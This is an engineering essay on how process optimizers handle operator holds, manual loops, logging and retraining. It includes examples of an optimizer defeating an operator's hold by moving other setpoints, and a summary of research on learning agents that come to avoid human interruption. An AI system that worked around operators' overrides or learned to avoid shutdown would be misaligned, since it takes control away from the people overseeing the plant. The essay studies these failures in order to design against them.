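Suppose the last accepted write to TC-101 was 150 °C and the tolerance is 0.1 °C. If the setpoint reads back as 149.97 °C, the difference is 0.03 °C, which is typical of the rounding that occurs when a controller stores numbers in small steps. If the log has no operator entry, the system does not set a hold and the optimizer continues. If the setpoint reads back as 146.0 °C, the difference is 4.0 °C. The log shows an entry from the console, so the system sets the hold. It would also set the hold if the log did not identify the source of the change.

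The tolerance has to be larger than one rounding step and smaller than the smallest change an operator would make. A tolerance of 0.1 °C suits TC-101 if operators adjust it by 0.5 °C or more.

The word "accepted" matters in the third line. If the optimizer sends 155.4 °C and the clamp reduces it to 155 °C, comparing the setpoint with the value sent would show a difference of 0.4 °C and produce a false hold. Rate limits cause a similar error. If the optimizer sends 152 °C and the limiter raises the setpoint from 150 °C by 0.1 °C a minute, the setpoint will be 150.5 °C after five minutes. This is 1.5 °C below the value sent but correct for that point in the ramp.

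If a program made the change, the check reports it but doesn't set a hold. The program might be a start-up sequence, or the optimizer itself if one of its writes went wrong. Either way, an engineer should look at it, and sending the old value again would only prolong the conflict.

The Adaptive Lighting release notes, *basnijholt/adaptive-lighting v1.32.0*, show how such checks fail in practice. They list two faults, both now fixed. The program's own updates kept restarting the timer that was supposed to end a manual hold. When lamps reported rounded values, the program could find a mismatch every time and repeat its commands endlessly. In a plant with inferred holds, the same rounding fault would set a hold that no operator had asked for. The new version also has an option to treat a lamp as manually controlled if it comes on and the program can't match the event to a known source. For lamps,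 users can choose whether to enable it, but a plant with operator priority should make it the default.

### The gap between reading and writing

An optimizer that reads the setpoints, calculates for 40 seconds and then writes can overwrite a change that it never had a chance to detect:

| Time | Event | Setpoint of TC-101 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05:00 | The optimizer reads all twelve setpoints and starts calculating | 150 °C |
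| 10:05:20 | The operator enters 146 °C | 146 °C |
| 10:05:40 | The optimizer writes 151 °C | 151 °C |
| 10:10:00 | The optimizer reads 151 °C, which matches its last write | 151 °C |

Programmers call this a race, because the outcome depends on who acts first. In a five-minute cycle the gap takes up 40 of every 300 seconds, so about 13 per cent of randomly timed changes fall into it. If operators change the optimizer's setpoints six times a day, they lose almost one change a day. The true share may be lower, because operators often react to something the optimizer has just written, and those changes come soon after a write, outside the gap.

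Some optimizers have a longer gap. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned optimizer that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested on the chillers of two large facilities. It also ran on a five-minute cycle and had to reach each decision within a minute of fresh readings. If an optimizer used the whole minute and shared its setpoints with operators, 20 per cent of the operators' changes would be at risk.

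If the event log records the source of each change, the check at 10:10 will find the operator's entry and set a hold, but the setpoint will already be 151 and the hold will keep it there. So when the log shows that the optimizer has overwritten an operator's value, the system should alert the operator and offer to restore that value, in this case 146.

The optimizer can make the gap much smaller by reading the setpoint again just before it writes and cancelling the write if the value has changed. If half a second passes between this read and the write, the share of changes at risk falls to 0.5 / 300, or about one in 600. At six changes a day, that is about one lost change every hundred days. The second read has to come from the controller, because a server that returns a stored copy two seconds old makes the gap two seconds longer.

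To close the gap completely, the comparison and the write have to happen together inside the controller. Engineers can arrange this with a counter that goes up by one whenever anybody changes the setpoint:

```
when the optimizer sends a new value and the count it last read:
    if there is no hold and the two counts match:
        accept the value and add 1 to the count
    else:
        refuse it and return the present setpoint and count
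```

Suppose the count is 41 when the optimizer reads it at 10:05:00. At 10:05:20 the operator enters 146, which raises the count to 42. At 10:05:40 the optimizer sends 151 with a count of 41, so the controller rejects it and the setpoint stays at 146. A counter is safer than a comparison of setpoint values because an operator may enter 146 and then return to 150, or may deliberately enter 150 again. Comparing values would miss these changes because the setpoint would still be 150, but the count would have gone up.

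This works only if the controller finishes one request before it starts the next, so that an operator's entry can't take effect between the comparison and the write. An ordinary write command carries a value but no condition, so engineers usually have to build the logic themselves, with spare tags for the value and the count. The optimizer should write the value first and the count last, and the logic should act only when the count arrives. Otherwise the logic might pair a new count with an old value.

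Remote cascade and the BACnet priority array avoid this race because the operator and the optimizer write to different places. But as with TC-101, the optimizer can still send settings that don't fit the operator's change. At 10:05:40 it has twelve new values ready, including one for TC-101, and it calculated the other eleven on the assumption that TC-101 would be at 151. If it drops only the TC-101 value and sends the rest, the plant runs for five minutes on settings meant for a hotter tank. It is usually better to discard the whole set and recalculate.

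### Optimizing around a held setpoint

Once a hold is in place, the optimizer should treat the held setpoint as fixed and solve again for the others. Predictive controllers have done this for decades. Qin and Badgwell's (2003) survey of commercial products describes how such a controller checks at every cycle which setpoints it may move. If one is unavailable, the controller treats it as a measured disturbance, which it can allow for but not change, and optimizes the rest.

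How easily a learned optimizer can do the same depends on how it chooses its values. The chiller optimizer that Luo and colleagues tested generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings, discards those that would break a constraint, and picks the best of the rest. An optimizer like this can hold TC-101 at 146 without retraining by generating only combinations with that value. Other learned optimizers use a neural network that produces all the setpoints in one step. Replacing one of its twelve outputs with 146 isn't enough, because the network calculated the other eleven to go with 150 or 151. Such a network needs to take the held value as an input and be trained on cases in which some setpoints were fixed.

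The optimizer's record of the plant has to contain the setpoint in force, not the one it last requested. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026) describes learned models, sold by Tan's employer Imubit, that use the previous one to two hours of plant data for each forecast. If the record showed 150 while the tank was at 146, the error would distort forecasts for up to two hours after the hold ended.

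Holds also take the optimizer into conditions nobody has tested. Each of twelve setpoints can be held or free, which gives 4,096 combinations. Qin and Badgwell call it nearly impossible to check in advance every reduced problem a predictive controller may meet. One danger is that the remaining setpoints have little effect on what the controller is trying to regulate, so it makes very large moves to achieve small corrections. Qin and Badgwell therefore recommend testing for this at every cycle. The held value itself can also be unusual. If an operator holds TC-101 at 130 °C, ten degrees below the optimizer's lower clamp, the model may have little or no data from that region, and its advice on the other eleven setpoints deserves less trust.

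In trials by Luo and colleagues, the optimizer had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, some based on values that the facility managers had picked. In some cycles the constraints conflicted and left no permissible action. The optimizer then handed control back to the building's rule-based system, and the engineers worked with Trane to find out which constraints conflicted.

If a hold causes this situation, the optimizer must not resolve it by releasing the hold. It should stop writing, let the plant's ordinary controls take over, and report the conflict in terms an operator can use, such as "With TC-101 held at 146 °C, the product is too thick for the next unit". It can often find which hold is responsible by repeating the calculation with each hold removed in turn, while leaving the actual holds in place. With three holds and 40 seconds per calculation, this takes two minutes, but it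 will fail if two holds are jointly responsible.

The optimizer may not need to stop altogether. Qin and Badgwell found that two of the leading products shut down immediately when they lost a measurement that engineers had marked as critical, but kept running without a less important one. A plant can classify its constraints the same way, so that the optimizer keeps running when a hold only makes an efficiency target unreachable.

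### When the optimizer works around the operator

An optimizer can leave a held setpoint alone and still defeat the purpose of the hold. Take a data centre with two chillers that feed equal flows of water into a common pipe. The temperature of the water supplied to the servers is the average of the two:

*S* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) / 2

To save energy, the optimizer keeps the supply at its upper limit of 8 °C, with both chillers set to 8 °C. An operator sees a row of servers getting hot and lowers chiller 1 to 6 °C, expecting a supply of 7 °C. The system sets a hold on chiller 1. In the next cycle, the optimizer keeps *x*₁ fixed at 6 and raises chiller 2 to 2 × 8 − 6 = 10 °C, which returns the supply to 8 °C. The servers stay hot, although every rule about holds has worked as designed.

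Learned optimizers are good at this kind of compensation, which is often desirable. In one facility that Luo and colleagues describe, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the common pipe. The optimizer learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get the required 45 °F in the pipe. It would presumably respond in much the same way to an offset an operator introduced on purpose.

Operators of conventional systems have noticed similar behaviour. Boder says one reason they switch predictive controllers off is that the controller relieves a constraint by moving a combination of variables they don't like. The controller's choice may be right, in which case Boder sees a need for training, or it may not account for something the operators know.

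Three remedies are available for the chillers:

| What the plant holds | Chiller 1 | Chiller 2 | Supply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller 1 only | 6 °C | 10 °C | 8 °C | The servers get no benefit |
| Both chillers as a group | 6 °C | 8 °C | 7 °C | The optimizer can't respond if conditions change |
| The result: supply no warmer than 7 °C | Free, perhaps 7 °C | Free, perhaps 7 °C | 7 °C | It works only for a result that the plant measures |
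| Everything: the optimizer is off | 6 °C | 8 °C, if the ordinary controls leave it there | 7 °C | The plant loses all of the optimizer's savings |

Holding the result of the operator's change is the most elegant remedy, because the operator gets cold water and the optimizer can still find the cheapest way to make it. But the operator has to express the purpose as a limit on something measurable. On TC-101 the purpose is to stop the product darkening, and no sensor measures colour. A measurable limit can also fail to serve the purpose. If the operator lowered chiller 1's setpoint to test that machine, a limit on the supply temperature would let the optimizer move the setpoint straight back.

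Operators don't have to state a purpose when they hold a group of setpoints, but engineers have to choose the group well. The optimizer that Luo and colleagues tested could also change the number of chillers running. If such an optimizer switches off chiller 1, holding that chiller's setpoint at 6 °C achieves nothing, so the group has to include the on/off command. Engineers can use the optimizer's own model to find likely members of a group. They fix one setpoint a few degrees from its usual value, solve for the rest, and note which ones move most. Repeating this for twelve setpoints, at 40 seconds each, takes eight minutes of computing. In small applications, the group may include everything the optimizer controls. PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, describes a learned controller at the Big West refinery that controls a distillation column mainly by adjusting the heat supplied at the bottom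 and the temperature of the liquid returning at the top, so holding both would be much the same as switching the controller off.

Suspending the optimizer is the bluntest remedy, and it should always be available. But if the ordinary controls also regulate the supply temperature, they may compensate for chiller 1 just as the optimizer did.

Holding the group is the best default for most plants, and holding the result is an alternative where it can be measured well. In either case, the operator's screen should show what the optimizer has changed since the hold began. In the example, a line such as "Chiller 2: 8 to 10 °C since 14:07" would have shown the operator why the servers were still hot.

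### What a hold covers and what operators see

A hold should apply to every automatic system that writes to the loop, unless the plant has deliberately exempted one. A start-up sequence and an old predictive controller also write to TC-101, and a flag that only the optimizer reads won't stop them. The flag should therefore be in the DCS, where the control logic can enforce it and restarting the optimizer can't erase it.

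Plants disagree about how narrowly operators may override a controller, according to Boder. Most let operators adjust limits and drop individual variables, but a few let them only switch the controller on or off and change some essential limits. The stricter policy keeps operators from gradually restricting the controller, and switching it off completely forces engineers to deal with the underlying problem. But Boder also observes that operators tend to switch off a whole large controller when only part of it is working badly. Narrow holds keep the rest running, but they can accumulate until the optimizer has almost nothing left to adjust. The plant should therefore track the number of held setpoints and call in an engineer when it passes, say, four of the twelve.

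Trane's *Override Details*, help text for building-control software, gives a useful minimum for the display. For each override it shows the time of creation, the objects affected, the requested value and the priority level, and for some timed overrides how much time is left. An operator who inherits a hold from the previous shift also needs to know who set it and why. For TC-101 the entry might read:

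| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Held value | 146 °C, since 10:02 |
| Set by | Console operator, day shift; inferred from a typed value |
| Reason | Product darkening, probably the new feedstock |
| Optimizer's present choice | 150 °C |
| Other setpoints moved since the hold began | None |
| Next review | Shift change, 18:00 |

The operator can enter the reason when there is time, but the rest should appear automatically. Showing the optimizer's current choice helps the operator anticipate what may happen after a release.

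### Expiry and forgotten holds

Forgotten holds are common enough that several kinds of source describe them. Cx Associates (2014) describes building equipment that may have been in manual operation for months, because a switch on a motor drive makes it easy to disable the automation indefinitely. *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* (McBeath, 2025), published on a vendor's website, describes a power outage that reset every system on a large campus. Four buildings then used less cooling and electricity than before, because the reset had cleared forgotten manual overrides. The outcome could have been worse, since a reset also clears overrides that people still need.

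A timer that releases every hold after, for example, eight hours would limit how long a forgotten hold can last, without needing anyone's attention. But as with temporary operator priority, the timer may run out while the product is still darkening, and by then the operator has probably stopped watching for it.

On the earlier figures for TC-101, a forgotten hold costs €5 an hour, or €10,800 over 90 days. Releasing a hold too early can spoil product at €5,000 an hour, which adds up to the same loss in a little over two hours. On a loop where a bad setpoint wastes only a few euros an hour, the comparison favours the timer.

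Siemens' defaults for timed holds follow a similar logic. If somebody suppresses an alarm during maintenance, the software restores it after 30 minutes, but it leaves a commanded output for a person to restore. A forgotten alarm suppression is dangerous and ending it moves no equipment, whereas releasing an output may start a machine. The timer runs on the automation station's clock, which is sensible for any hold because a wrong clock on the operator's computer then can't end it early.

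A hold can also end with an event. In Siemens room controls, a manual light setting overrides the automation until a schedule, a central command, a button or a sensor that finds the room empty releases the setting. An empty room is a good signal because the person's reason for the setting probably no longer applies. In a plant, the equivalent might be the end of a batch or a change of feed tank. For the darkening product, ending the hold when the current delivery of feedstock is used up is better than ending it after a fixed number of hours.

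On loops like TC-101, where a premature release could do harm, the timer or event should trigger a prompt to the operator and leave the hold in place. If nobody answers, the hold stays and the prompt goes to the shift supervisor. Automatic release is reasonable on loops where it could only reduce efficiency, if the operator gets a warning and can extend the hold with one press. Even then, the optimizer shouldn't resume at full speed, and the plant needs conditions for handing the loop back.

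A list that both operators go through at shift change will probably get more attention than an alarm for every old hold. Cx Associates point out that operators in many facilities already get more alarms than they can handle, so a "not in auto" alarm could easily be missed. The plant can reserve alarms for holds that have missed their review or begun to push the process towards a limit.

The list is more useful if it puts the expensive holds first. In *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024) developed a tool for a closely related problem at a refinery of the Slovak company Slovnaft, where operators temporarily tighten the limits of a predictive controller and don't always restore them. The tool calculates the best operating point with the current limits, then recalculates it with one tightened limit back at its documented value. The difference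 is the cost of tightening that limit. At one moment in a 48-hour record, seven of the controller's 58 limits were candidates for the list. The tool recommended leaving four alone because they were at their documented values, and restoring the other three. An operator had tightened one of these three for 12 hours and then put it back. Vargan and colleagues concluded that the other two needed a closer look. The refinery uses the procedure, and each calculation takes about seven seconds.

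An optimizer could rank holds in the same way, with one extra calculation for each. But the ranking would rest on the optimizer's own model, which may leave out the operator's reason for a hold. The hold on TC-101 could rank as the most wasteful on the day it was saving the batch. So people should use the list to choose which holds to discuss first, and shouldn't release a hold because of its rank alone.

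Emerson's *Connect+ Setpoint Management User Guide* shows how a company can organize that discussion. The software is for shops with refrigeration, heating and lighting, where contractors change setpoints and the values drift over time. It regularly compares the live setpoints with stored benchmarks and lists every deviation. A specialist approves or rejects each one, and a contractor whose change is rejected can contest the decision and explain the reason. In a process plant, the process engineer could do this review. If the engineer keeps approving the same hold, the model or the clamps probably need to change. For example, a month of holds at 146 °C on TC-101 is good evidence that 150 °C is no longer the right setpoint.

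## Handling loops switched to manual under a running optimizer

A hold stops the optimizer from changing a setpoint, but the loop still controls to that setpoint. In manual, the setpoint has no effect, and the optimizer may get no sign of this because the loop can keep accepting and acknowledging the optimizer's writes.

### Two hours in manual

At 13:00 the steam valve on TC-101 begins to stick. The operator switches the loop to manual, fixes the output at 40 per cent and calls maintenance, and the tank settles at 147 °C. The optimizer doesn't check the loop's mode. It calculates a target of 150 °C, 3 °C above the tank's temperature, and raises its commanded setpoint by 0.5 °C, the maximum change per five-minute cycle. At the next cycle the tank is still at 147 °C, so the optimizer adds another 0.5 °C.

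By 15:00 it has done this 24 times, and the command is 150 + 24 × 0.5 = 162 °C. This is windup, as happens in a PID controller's integral term, but one layer higher. It doesn't affect the plant until 15:02, when the valve works again and the operator returns the loop to automatic. The loop then starts heating the tank towards 162 °C, only 8 °C below the temperature at which the trip shuts off the steam.

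Many controllers have a feature called bumpless transfer, which sounds like protection against this but only prevents a jump in the valve. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes an AI agent supervising eight simulated loops, gives the formula for a controller with proportional and integral action. At the moment of the switch, the controller sets its integral term to:

*I* = *u*manual − *b* − *K*p × *e*

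Here *u*manual is the valve opening the operator left, *b* is a fixed offset and *e* is the error. On TC-101 the opening is 40 per cent, the offset is zero, *K*p is 2 per cent per degree and the error is 162 − 147 = 15 °C, so *I* = 40 − 30 = 10 per cent. The output starts at 10 + 30 = 40 per cent, where the operator had it. But the error is still 15 °C, so the integral term grows. With an integral constant of 0.2 per cent per degree per minute, the integral term opens the valve by about 3 percentage points in the first minute and continues to open it after that. The operator sees a smooth transfer and a steady rise in temperature, which for a while looks like a tank returning to 150 °C.

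A clamp at 155 °C limits the damage but can prolong it. If the optimizer doesn't account for the clamp, its internal command still reaches 162 °C. Once the tank is too hot, the optimizer lowers the command by 0.5 °C per cycle, so the command takes 14 cycles, or 70 minutes, to fall to 155 °C. The loop's setpoint stays at 155 °C until then.

An optimizer that calculates each setpoint from scratch would have kept writing 150 °C. Windup occurs only when each command builds on the previous one, as it does in some learned optimizers. BCOOLER, the chiller optimizer that Luo and colleagues tested, generates candidate settings by stepping up or down from the previous cycle's values. With such a design, engineers should check whether the "previous value" is the one the optimizer sent or the one the plant used. Reading the setpoint back from TC-101 doesn't show which value the plant used, because in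 manual the loop still stores each value written to it and returns that value when read.

The optimizer may also make up the missing heat elsewhere, much as it used the second chiller to cancel an operator's change to the first. If it controls a preheater on the tank's feed, and each degree of preheating warms the tank by half a degree, it can recover the 3 °C by raising the preheater temperature by 6 °C. The tank reaches 150 °C and nothing looks wrong, but the plant is paying for extra preheating to compensate for a valve that somebody is repairing.

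### Keeping the command close to the plant

The oldest remedy is setpoint tracking. ABB's *800xA for MOD 300 Operation*, a DCS manual, describes it for an upper and a lower loop in cascade. While the lower loop is in manual, its setpoint follows its own measurement. The upper loop's output follows that setpoint, and the upper loop's setpoint follows the upper measurement. All these values therefore match the current measurements when the operator switches the lower loop back, and neither loop has an error to correct.

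The chain ABB describes ends at the upper loop, but an optimizer is one more layer above it. With tracking on TC-101, the setpoint is 147 °C when the operator returns the loop to automatic at 15:02. At 15:05 the optimizer, whose own command has kept climbing, writes 162.5 °C, so tracking has only delayed the jump by three minutes.

To prevent windup, the optimizer needs a back-calculated value, which a lower controller sends to the one above it as a starting point. NI lists such an output for supervisory computers that use remote cascade. While the loop is in manual, the optimizer replaces its command with this value every cycle, so it has nothing to wind up. Engineers should check the source of the value. For the similar value that one block sends to another, NI offers a choice between the setpoint and the process variable. If tracking is off and the value comes from the setpoint, the optimizer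 will start from an outdated setpoint.

The safeguards give these results on TC-101:

| Safeguard | Setpoint when the loop returns at 15:02 | Setpoint after the optimizer's write at 15:05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 162 °C | 162.5 °C |
| Clamp at 155 °C | 155 °C | 155 °C |
| Setpoint tracking | 147 °C | 162.5 °C |
| Setpoint tracking and clamp | 147 °C | 155 °C |
| Setpoint tracking and back-calculated value | 147 °C | 147.5 °C |

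Even with a back-calculated value, an optimizer that still treats TC-101's setpoint as adjustable will calculate the other eleven setpoints for a temperature it can't deliver. It should drop the loop from the optimization until the loop is available again. This resembles optimizing around a held setpoint, except that a hold keeps the temperature near the setpoint, while in manual only the valve position is constant and the temperature drifts with the feed and the steam pressure. The optimizer should therefore use the measured temperature, updated every cycle. If it assumes a fixed 147 °C and colder feed cools the tank to 143 °C, it will calculate the other settings for a tank that is 4 °C hotter than the real one.

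The mode check also has to follow the whole path from the setpoint to the valve. A temperature loop can be in automatic while the steam-flow loop below it is in manual, in which case the temperature loop's output goes nowhere. A valve that is already fully open causes a similar problem in automatic, because raising the setpoint can't produce any more heat. The following check covers these cases:

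```
for each loop, at the start of a cycle:
    read the actual mode of this loop and of every loop below it

    if any of them is ignoring its setpoint:
        command = back-calculated value
        treat the process variable as a measured disturbance
        mark this cycle in the training data
    else:
        start from the setpoint in use
        move by at most 0.5 °C
        if the valve is at a limit, don't push it further that way
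```

The optimizer should keep sending the back-calculated value. According to NI, a loop in remote cascade sheds to another mode if the supervisory computer doesn't update the loop's setpoint within a specified time. If the optimizer had stopped writing, the loop could therefore leave remote cascade again soon after the operator returned it to that mode.

### The fired heater that shed to manual

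A control system can also switch a loop to manual by itself. Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) describes a refinery furnace that nearly burned during a start-up. Its fuel changed from something close to natural gas to a richer mixture of ethane, propane and hydrogen, which gives more heat. When the measured temperature rose above the top of its range, the control system treated the reading as bad and switched the loop to manual, holding the last output. That output supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising, and no one noticed the switch during the busy start-up.

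The case shows how a loop can drop out of automatic just when the plant most needs it, though no learned optimizer was involved. It comes from a columnist, John Rezabek, who names neither the plant nor the date, so it is an illustration and not evidence of how often this happens.

Shedding stops a loop from acting on a bad reading. If a temperature sensor fails and reads far too high, for example, the loop would otherwise cut the fuel unnecessarily. Rezabek objects to the default setting that makes a PID block shed when a reading is marked uncertain. Newer devices mark a reading this way when it passes the configured range, even if the sensor is still measuring accurately, and the block then sheds unless an engineer has ticked "use uncertain as good". Replacing a 1999 device with a 2024 model can therefore introduce this behaviour unintentionally.

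An optimizer above that heater could have lowered the temperature setpoint every five minutes with no effect on the fuel, and the corrections would have looked reasonable in its log. An operator hold wouldn't have helped, because no operator had entered anything to trigger it. The optimizer has to read the loop's actual mode, and if the loop drops out of its control without anyone switching it, the optimizer should alert the operator in the same cycle. Even five minutes may be too long on a heater, so the DCS needs its own alarm for a shed loop.

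### How many loops run in manual

The best-known count is about 25 years old. In *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, Desborough and Miller classified 26,000 PID controllers from a range of process industries and put 36 per cent of them in a category called "open loop". The category included loops that were either in manual or had their output stuck at a limit for more than 30 per cent of the data, so the share in manual was probably lower than 36 per cent. This was normal for some of the loops, such as one for a bypass used only during start-ups, but many were obsolete or had a problem that prevented automatic control.

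In *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights into control loop performance*, Nash (2020) used data from 116 plants and found that 14 per cent of loops spent most of their time outside their normal mode, while another 5 per cent were occasionally outside it. Nash compares this with a 1993 estimate of more than 30 per cent by David Ender, who ran a process-control company, and concludes that the industry has improved.

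It may well have, but the two figures are hard to compare. Nash describes Ender's findings as anecdotal. The 116 plants were customers of Control Station, the loop-monitoring company that Nash runs, and plants that buy such software are probably more likely to repair their loops. "Outside normal mode" also includes loops that normally run in cascade but are in automatic, as well as loops in manual.

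The older figure, that a typical plant runs 30 per cent of its loops in manual, is still in circulation. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) repeats it from a claim made the year before. Rice, also writing for Control Station, drew on data from nearly 200 plants in *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line* (July 2026). Loops that staff thought were working well often turned out to be saturated, in the wrong mode or failing to follow their setpoints. Rice gives no percentage, so Nash's 14 per cent is the better number for planning.

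At that rate, twelve random loops have an 84 per cent chance (1 − 0.86¹²) of including at least one that is mostly outside its normal mode. An optimizer's loops should do better than a random selection, because engineers usually repair them first. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) points out that some of the benefit credited to advanced control often comes from these repairs. It recommends starting the search for faulty loops with those that operators always keep in manual, since operators quickly lose patience with a controller that works badly.

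Repairs won't eliminate manual operation. Nash reports that operators tend to switch critical or dangerous loops to manual near a constraint or during large changes in production rate. An optimizer probably has little data from those conditions, so it tends to lose control of loops when its model is least reliable.

### When the log stores the wrong action

Windup ends soon after the loop returns from manual. But if the optimizer learns from its own records, two hours in manual can affect its model for much longer.

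The day of the sticking valve has 288 cycles. In 264 of them TC-101 is in automatic. Assume that the commanded setpoint then varies around 150 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that the tank follows it exactly. In the other 24 cycles, the command climbs from 150.5 to 162 °C while the tank stays at 147 °C. An engineer who fits a straight line to the tank temperature against the commanded setpoint should get a slope of 1, because each degree of setpoint produces a degree of temperature. With *x* for the command and *y* for the temperature, the fit gives:

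slope = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² = −148.5 / 1,410.9 ≈ −0.1

This model predicts that raising the setpoint makes the tank slightly colder. The 24 manual cycles outweigh the other 264 because windup produced the most extreme commands of the day, and a least-squares fit gives extreme values the most weight. With 30 days of data and only one such episode, the slope recovers to 0.83, still 17 per cent too low. A neural network would fit the data differently, and could separate the manual cycles from the others if it had the loop's mode as an input. Without the mode, it would be fitted to the same contradictory examples.

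The log should therefore store the value the optimizer sent, the setpoint in use, the actual mode and the loop output. In manual, the action that affected the tank was a valve opening of 40 per cent, and a model that includes valve positions can still learn from it.

A tag's name alone doesn't show which of these values it holds. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Data Quality Over Quantity* that a tag may look like a raw measurement but contain a calculated value that the system has filtered or clipped. They recommend checking the control system's logic diagrams. They also note that the constant setpoint of a loop that always runs in manual adds nothing meaningful to a data set.

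### BCOOLER and the model that ignored its actions

Luo and colleagues retrained BCOOLER's model every day on all the data collected up to that day, adding about 300 examples each time. If Monday's log had recorded settings that the chillers never received, Tuesday's model would have learned from them, and the error could have affected how it ran the plant that day.

The action BCOOLER requested could differ from what the plant carried out in several ways. The building system ran its own safety checks on each action and could modify it before passing it to the equipment. Luo and colleagues don't say whether the training data contained the requested action or the modified one. During the live tests, engineers also made several changes to the software that turned BCOOLER's actions into equipment commands, so the same logged action may have had different effects in different weeks. BCOOLER also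 always produced settings for both of the plant's cooling modes, and the plant ignored those that didn't apply.

Luo and colleagues found that an early model often ignored its actions and predicted energy use from the sensor readings alone. They attribute this to the historical data, which came from a rule-based controller that had kept many settings the same throughout, so the model had hardly any examples of what happened when they changed. The usual measure of prediction error looked good, which shows that a model can lose the connection between actions and results without anyone noticing. The case is not evidence that overrides or modified actions spoiled the training.

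The team found the fault by changing one action at a time and checking how the prediction changed. In one test, they started with the chillers set to 42 °F, shifted the setpoint by half a degree each way, and compared the predicted change in energy use with what engineering knowledge and past data suggested. They collected a few dozen such relationships and used the average error across them as the main criterion for deploying a new model.

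A plant can do the same for TC-101. If the model predicts almost no change in tank temperature when the setpoint rises by 1 °C, the engineer should look for manual periods in the training data before adjusting the model.

To repair their model, Luo and colleagues cut its inputs to 50 of the 176 available measurements. The model still missed some relationships, including how the number of condenser pumps affects energy use, so they stopped training it on the old controller's data, which were about ten times as plentiful as BCOOLER's. BCOOLER's data were more varied because it chose an exploratory action 5 per cent of the time, or about 14 times a day. Such exploration helps only when the actions reach the equipment. On a loop in manual, it would add more examples of commands with no effect.

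### Safe interruptibility

Even with a perfect log, an optimizer might learn to avoid whatever makes operators intervene. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem for reinforcement learning. Its example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

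Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as part of its task. Let π be the agent's own policy and πINT the policy that somebody imposes during an interruption. The probability that the agent takes action *a* is then:

θ × *I* × πINT(*a*) + (1 − θ × *I*) × π(*a*)

*I* is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the call for an interruption in the current situation, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys the call. An agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 over time while the agent's own policy still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. This must hold for every pattern of interruptions and every imposed policy.

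A small example from the paper shows what goes wrong otherwise. An agent can take a route that earns 0.9 at every step with no risk of interruption, or one that earns 1 at every step but where somebody may force it to take a step that earns nothing. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the higher-reward route is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 and the other 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the value of the higher-reward route falls to 1.75 or less. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task then always chooses the 0.9 route, where it is never interrupted.

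#### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate *Q*, the long-run reward from taking an action in a given state. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made of the reward just received, *r*, and the estimated value of the next state, discounted by a factor γ:

Q-learning: target = *r* + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

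Sarsa: target = *r* + γ × (value of the action actually taken in the next state)

For example, an optimizer with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state where its best action is worth 10, but the operator takes over and imposes one worth 4. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as if the operator had done nothing. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If operators intervene in that state half the time, a Sarsa optimizer's estimate settles around 7.3, and the optimizer starts to avoid actions that lead there.

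Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that unmodified Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change, so that its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment. They leave open whether every algorithm can be made safely interruptible, and name policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, as a doubtful case.

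#### Conditions that a plant doesn't meet

The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. In a plant, temperatures are continuous, a ruined batch can't return to its earlier state, and clamps are there to stop the optimizer from trying every action. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of infinite time, but chillers foul and sensors drift within months.

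The probability θ is a more practical obstacle, because some interruptions have to fail early on. Otherwise the agent might never explore the situations in which people always step in. One schedule in the paper is θ = 1 − *c* / log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 and one step every five minutes, *t* is 105,120 after a year and θ is about 0.91, so the optimizer would still ignore one attempted takeover in eleven or twelve. A smaller *c* would reduce the number of failures, but no plant should accept a switch to manual that sometimes fails.

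Q-learning also needs a record of the action the plant received, because it updates the estimate for that action. If the log shows 162 °C when the operator had fixed the valve at 40 per cent, the update credits the result to the wrong action, and the proof no longer applies. Safe interruptibility therefore requires accurate logging.

Many optimizers don't use Q-learning. BCOOLER's model learned from the plant's actual average power use over the following 15 minutes, or three cycles. If an operator had taken over during that time, the average would have included the effects of the operator's settings. In this respect BCOOLER resembled Sarsa more than Q-learning, so a plant can't rely on the Q-learning result for an optimizer of this kind.

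The most important assumption for TC-101 is that the designers have given the agent the right reward, and the optimizer's reward leaves out product colour. Safe interruptibility keeps an optimizer from learning to avoid its operators, but also from learning anything from their interventions. If operators repeatedly take over because the product darkens at 150 °C, a safely interruptible optimizer will keep choosing 150 °C, as the definition requires.

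### Learning from an operator's interventions

To learn from operators, an optimizer needs data showing which part of each action was theirs. Abu-Khalaf, Karaman and Rus (2019), in *Shared Linear Quadratic Regulation Control*, developed a method for a person and a learning controller that steer one system together. The system receives the sum of their inputs, and the controller measures the person's input separately. The controller can then improve its own policy using data produced by another policy, by correcting for the difference between the action the system received and the one being evaluated. It needs no model of the person's behaviour and can learn to take over completely.

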